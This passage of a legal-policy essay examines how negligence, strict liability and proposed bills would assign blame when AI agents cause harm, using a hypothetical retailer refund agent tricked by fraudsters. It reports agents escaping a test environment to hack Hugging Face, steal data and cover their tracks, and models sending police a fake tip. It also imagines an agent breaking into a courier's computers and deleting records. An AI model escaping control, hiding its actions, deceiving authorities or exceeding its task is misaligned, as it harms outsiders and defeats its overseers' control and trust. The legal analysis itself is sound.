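Guidance can affect these cases too. In most states, courts consider industry standards when they decide whether a design was defective. A minority do not, and Fryc cites the Pennsylvania case *Sullivan v. Werner* (2021) as an example. A jury in one state might therefore see a NIST document that a jury in another state would not. Fryc also writes that following NIST's or ISO's standards can be "dispositive" in most of these cases, meaning it can settle them. That seems too strong, since DaimlerChrysler met a binding federal standard in *Flax* and still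 lost.

### The Hugging Face lawsuit

Several of the most serious agent incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese report on a Senate hearing, 葉 (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they tried to steal data and cover their tracks. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

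On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer system, or causing access to it, "knowingly and without permission". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent a repeat. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The agents did not hack LASST, so OpenAI may also argue that LASST has no right to sue.

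To win the computer crime claim, LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, not that it was negligent. The court could therefore rule for either side without deciding what a careful developer would have done. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. LASST could perhaps also cite official warnings to show what OpenAI knew about the danger, but not the Key Practices, which came out three months after the attack.

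LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to the online retailer as well as OpenAI, so the retailer couldn't use that defence if its refund agent cost a Californian customer money. But a customer suing for negligence would still have to identify a precaution that the retailer should have taken, and guidance would be an obvious place to look for one.

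The Hugging Face attack may change what courts expect deployers to foresee. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will increasingly expect companies using agents to have reasonable protections, because attacks by agents will look foreseeable. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises deployers to document their controls.

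These are predictions, and the retailer could reply that agents escaping from an AI company's test have little bearing on an agent that issues refunds. The retailer would have more trouble dismissing the six cyber security agencies' advice from May, which includes an example of manipulated refunds.

### Dividing the blame between developer and deployer

OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so LASST can treat it as both developer and deployer. Most businesses buy their agents from another company, and after an accident the developer and the deployer can blame each other.

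Suppose the refund fraud costs customers $500,000 and they sue both the retailer and the model's developer. The developer argues that fraudsters can trick any model, and that the retailer let this one pay out money without a limit. The retailer argues that it could not retrain the model or see how the developer had tested it. Both have a point, and both could cite official guidance. The developer could cite the six agencies' advice to deployers on limiting an agent's access, and the retailer could cite the warning about hidden instructions in NIST's Generative AI Profile.

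If a state divides damages by fault and the jury puts 70% of the blame on the retailer, the retailer owes the customers $350,000 of the $500,000 in damages and the developer owes $150,000. But the developer's contract may require the retailer to repay the $150,000. According to PYMNTS, Frankfurt Kurnit says that such terms don't bind consumers, and that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. The customers could therefore still collect from the developer, but if the clause held up between the two companies, the retailer would end up paying the whole $500,000 and the developer would have less reason to make its model harder to trick.

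The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would restrict this practice by making contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by an AI system, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The bill would also let a court hold a deployer liable in the developer's place in some circumstances, so it wouldn't always help these smaller firms.

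Fault will be harder to divide when a customer's own shopping agent asks for the refund and the retailer's agent grants it. Four companies might then have built or deployed the two agents, and each could say that another company's agent started the problem.

### Relying on lawsuits instead of rules

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if its creators had to answer for their products, Stanciuc reports. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives a good argument for this, explaining that a company expecting to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks before releasing a system. The company can also choose its own precautions, so Congress doesn't have to guess which ones will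 work on next year's models.

Under existing negligence law, creators are liable only if they fell below the standard of care, and a court has to decide what that standard was. If the administration writes no binding rules, courts will have more reason to consult the voluntary guidance its agencies publish.

Those agencies and the White House have not been consistent about what is voluntary. Eastland reports that on 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened them with unspecified consequences. A week later, the Key Practices listed notifying the government as one of ten voluntary steps. A developer sued over an incident it had not disclosed could cite the Key Practices to argue that disclosure was voluntary, while the claimant's lawyer would quote the Force's "must" to argue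 that it was required.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, favours liability but thinks current law has a gap. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Suppose the retailer asks an agent to find a missing parcel, and the agent breaks into the courier's computers and deletes some records. An employee who did this deliberately would have committed a crime. Nobody can prosecute the agent, and the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. The retailer only wanted to know where the parcel was, and the developer didn't know about the search. The courier could sue for negligence, but it would lose if the retailer and the developer had both been careful. Even if one had been careless, the courier might lose because the court could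 find no duty of care over a purely financial loss.

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Weil describes the worst case for current law, where an agent does something that nobody planned and that reasonable precautions would not have stopped. By contrast, Perplexity meant its agent to log in to Amazon accounts, so Amazon had an obvious company to sue.

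Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders, companies that make or use them have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. For example, the refund agent's payout cap still leaves the retailer's customers with an expected loss of $10,000 a year, but Hand's formula does not require the retailer to pay for staff checks as well. Because the retailer has taken reasonable care, its customers bear the remaining loss under negligence law.

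This does not by itself make negligence the wrong test. Careful drivers injure people too, and the law usually leaves the victims to bear those losses or lets insurance cover them. The customers also chose to deal with the retailer and may have rights under the contract of sale. The courier is in a worse position because it never agreed to deal with the agent. Hugging Face likewise never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Hawthorne's doubt is most convincing for victims like these, especially if the possible damage is large.

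### Strict liability

The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks to others however careful people are. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and draws a parallel with developing frontier AI.

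Testing a model that can break out and hack other companies fits that description fairly well, but using an agent to pay refunds does not. Retailers, airlines and Wall Street firms are deploying agents, so using one is no longer uncommon, and an agent with a cap on its refunds can only do limited damage.

The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill that would apply strict liability. It argues that proving negligence is an "impossible burden" for victims because only a few companies hold the evidence about how developers trained and tested their models. "Impossible" is an exaggeration, since claimants can demand documents once they have sued, and the family in *Flax* won partly through testimony about what DaimlerChrysler's own safety team had concluded. But such cases are expensive, and a courier that had lost $20,000 would probably not bring one.

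### The Hawley-Murphy bill and Trahan's draft

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The bill would make a developer liable for hacking by its agent if the developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

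| | Hawley-Murphy bill | Trahan's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Hacking by agents | Harm by agents |
| Can a developer escape liability by taking reasonable care? | Yes | No |
| Test for the firm using the agent | It knows that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage | The draft is aimed at developers |
| Importance of guidance in a case against a developer | High | Low |

Both bills were at an early stage in October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced their bill, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called it "upcoming" the same day. Roll Call also noted that Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Trahan's press release of 7 October, which Targeted News Service carried,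 described her text as a discussion draft, a version that members of Congress release for comment before they introduce a bill.

Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, guidance would help a court decide whether a developer should have known that its agent could hack and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The Key Practices tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, so a developer could hardly claim to be surprised. To defend its safeguards, the developer would show the court its network limits and its method of stopping an agent, and the other side would look for a recommended practice that it had skipped.

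This could give a voluntary document a role in criminal trials, because the bill covers criminal as well as civil liability. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, according to 葉. The Key Practices are a poor guide to avoiding that, because they don't specify how much monitoring is enough.

The bill's test for firms that use agents depends on what they know. That may discourage the retailer from testing its agent, since a bad result could prove that it knew about the danger. Guidance would matter less under this test, because a published warning shows that agents in general can hack, but not that the retailer knew its own agent would.

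Under Trahan's draft, a court would need to decide whether a developer's agent caused the harm and how much it cost, but not what reasonable care required of the developer. A developer that had followed all ten Key Practices would therefore owe as much as one that had followed none, if their agents caused the same harm. The draft is aimed at developers, so a customer suing the retailer would presumably still have to prove negligence, and guidance would keep its usual role in that case.

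### How the two rules change a developer's choices

Suppose a developer's agent would cause other people $10 million of harm a year without safeguards. The safeguards in official guidance cost $2 million a year and reduce the harm to $4 million. The developer's engineers also know of a new safeguard that isn't in any guidance. Adding it would cost another $1 million a year and reduce the harm to $1 million. The table assumes that courts treat the guidance as the standard of care and that every victim with a valid claim is paid in full.

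| What the developer does | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Developer's total cost if it pays only when careless | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Follows the guidance | $2m | $4m | $2m | $6m |
| Adds the new safeguard | $3m | $1m | $3m | $4m |

The new safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm, so under strict liability the developer saves $2 million by adding it. If the developer pays only when it is careless, its cheapest choice is to follow the guidance and do no more. A court that applied Hand's formula should require the safeguard under either rule, because it prevents more harm than it costs. But the victims' lawyers would have to know that the safeguard existed, and the developer has no reason to tell them.

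The best argument for strict liability when precautions are changing quickly is that it makes the developer keep looking for better ones, whether or not an agency has updated its advice.

Strict liability works less well if the developer can't pay. A start-up with $500,000 has no more than that to lose, so the threat of a $50 million claim gives it little extra reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help, if insurers were willing to sell it.

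Making the developer pay can also make the deployer less careful. If the retailer's customers could recover their losses from the developer, the retailer would have less reason to buy the payout cap, although it might still worry about its reputation or a negligence claim. The developer could respond by requiring a payout cap in its terms of use, and it could most easily find suitable requirements in the agencies' published advice. That guidance could then bind the retailer through a contract, as SP 800-171 binds defence contractors, even though it would no longer protect the developer in court.
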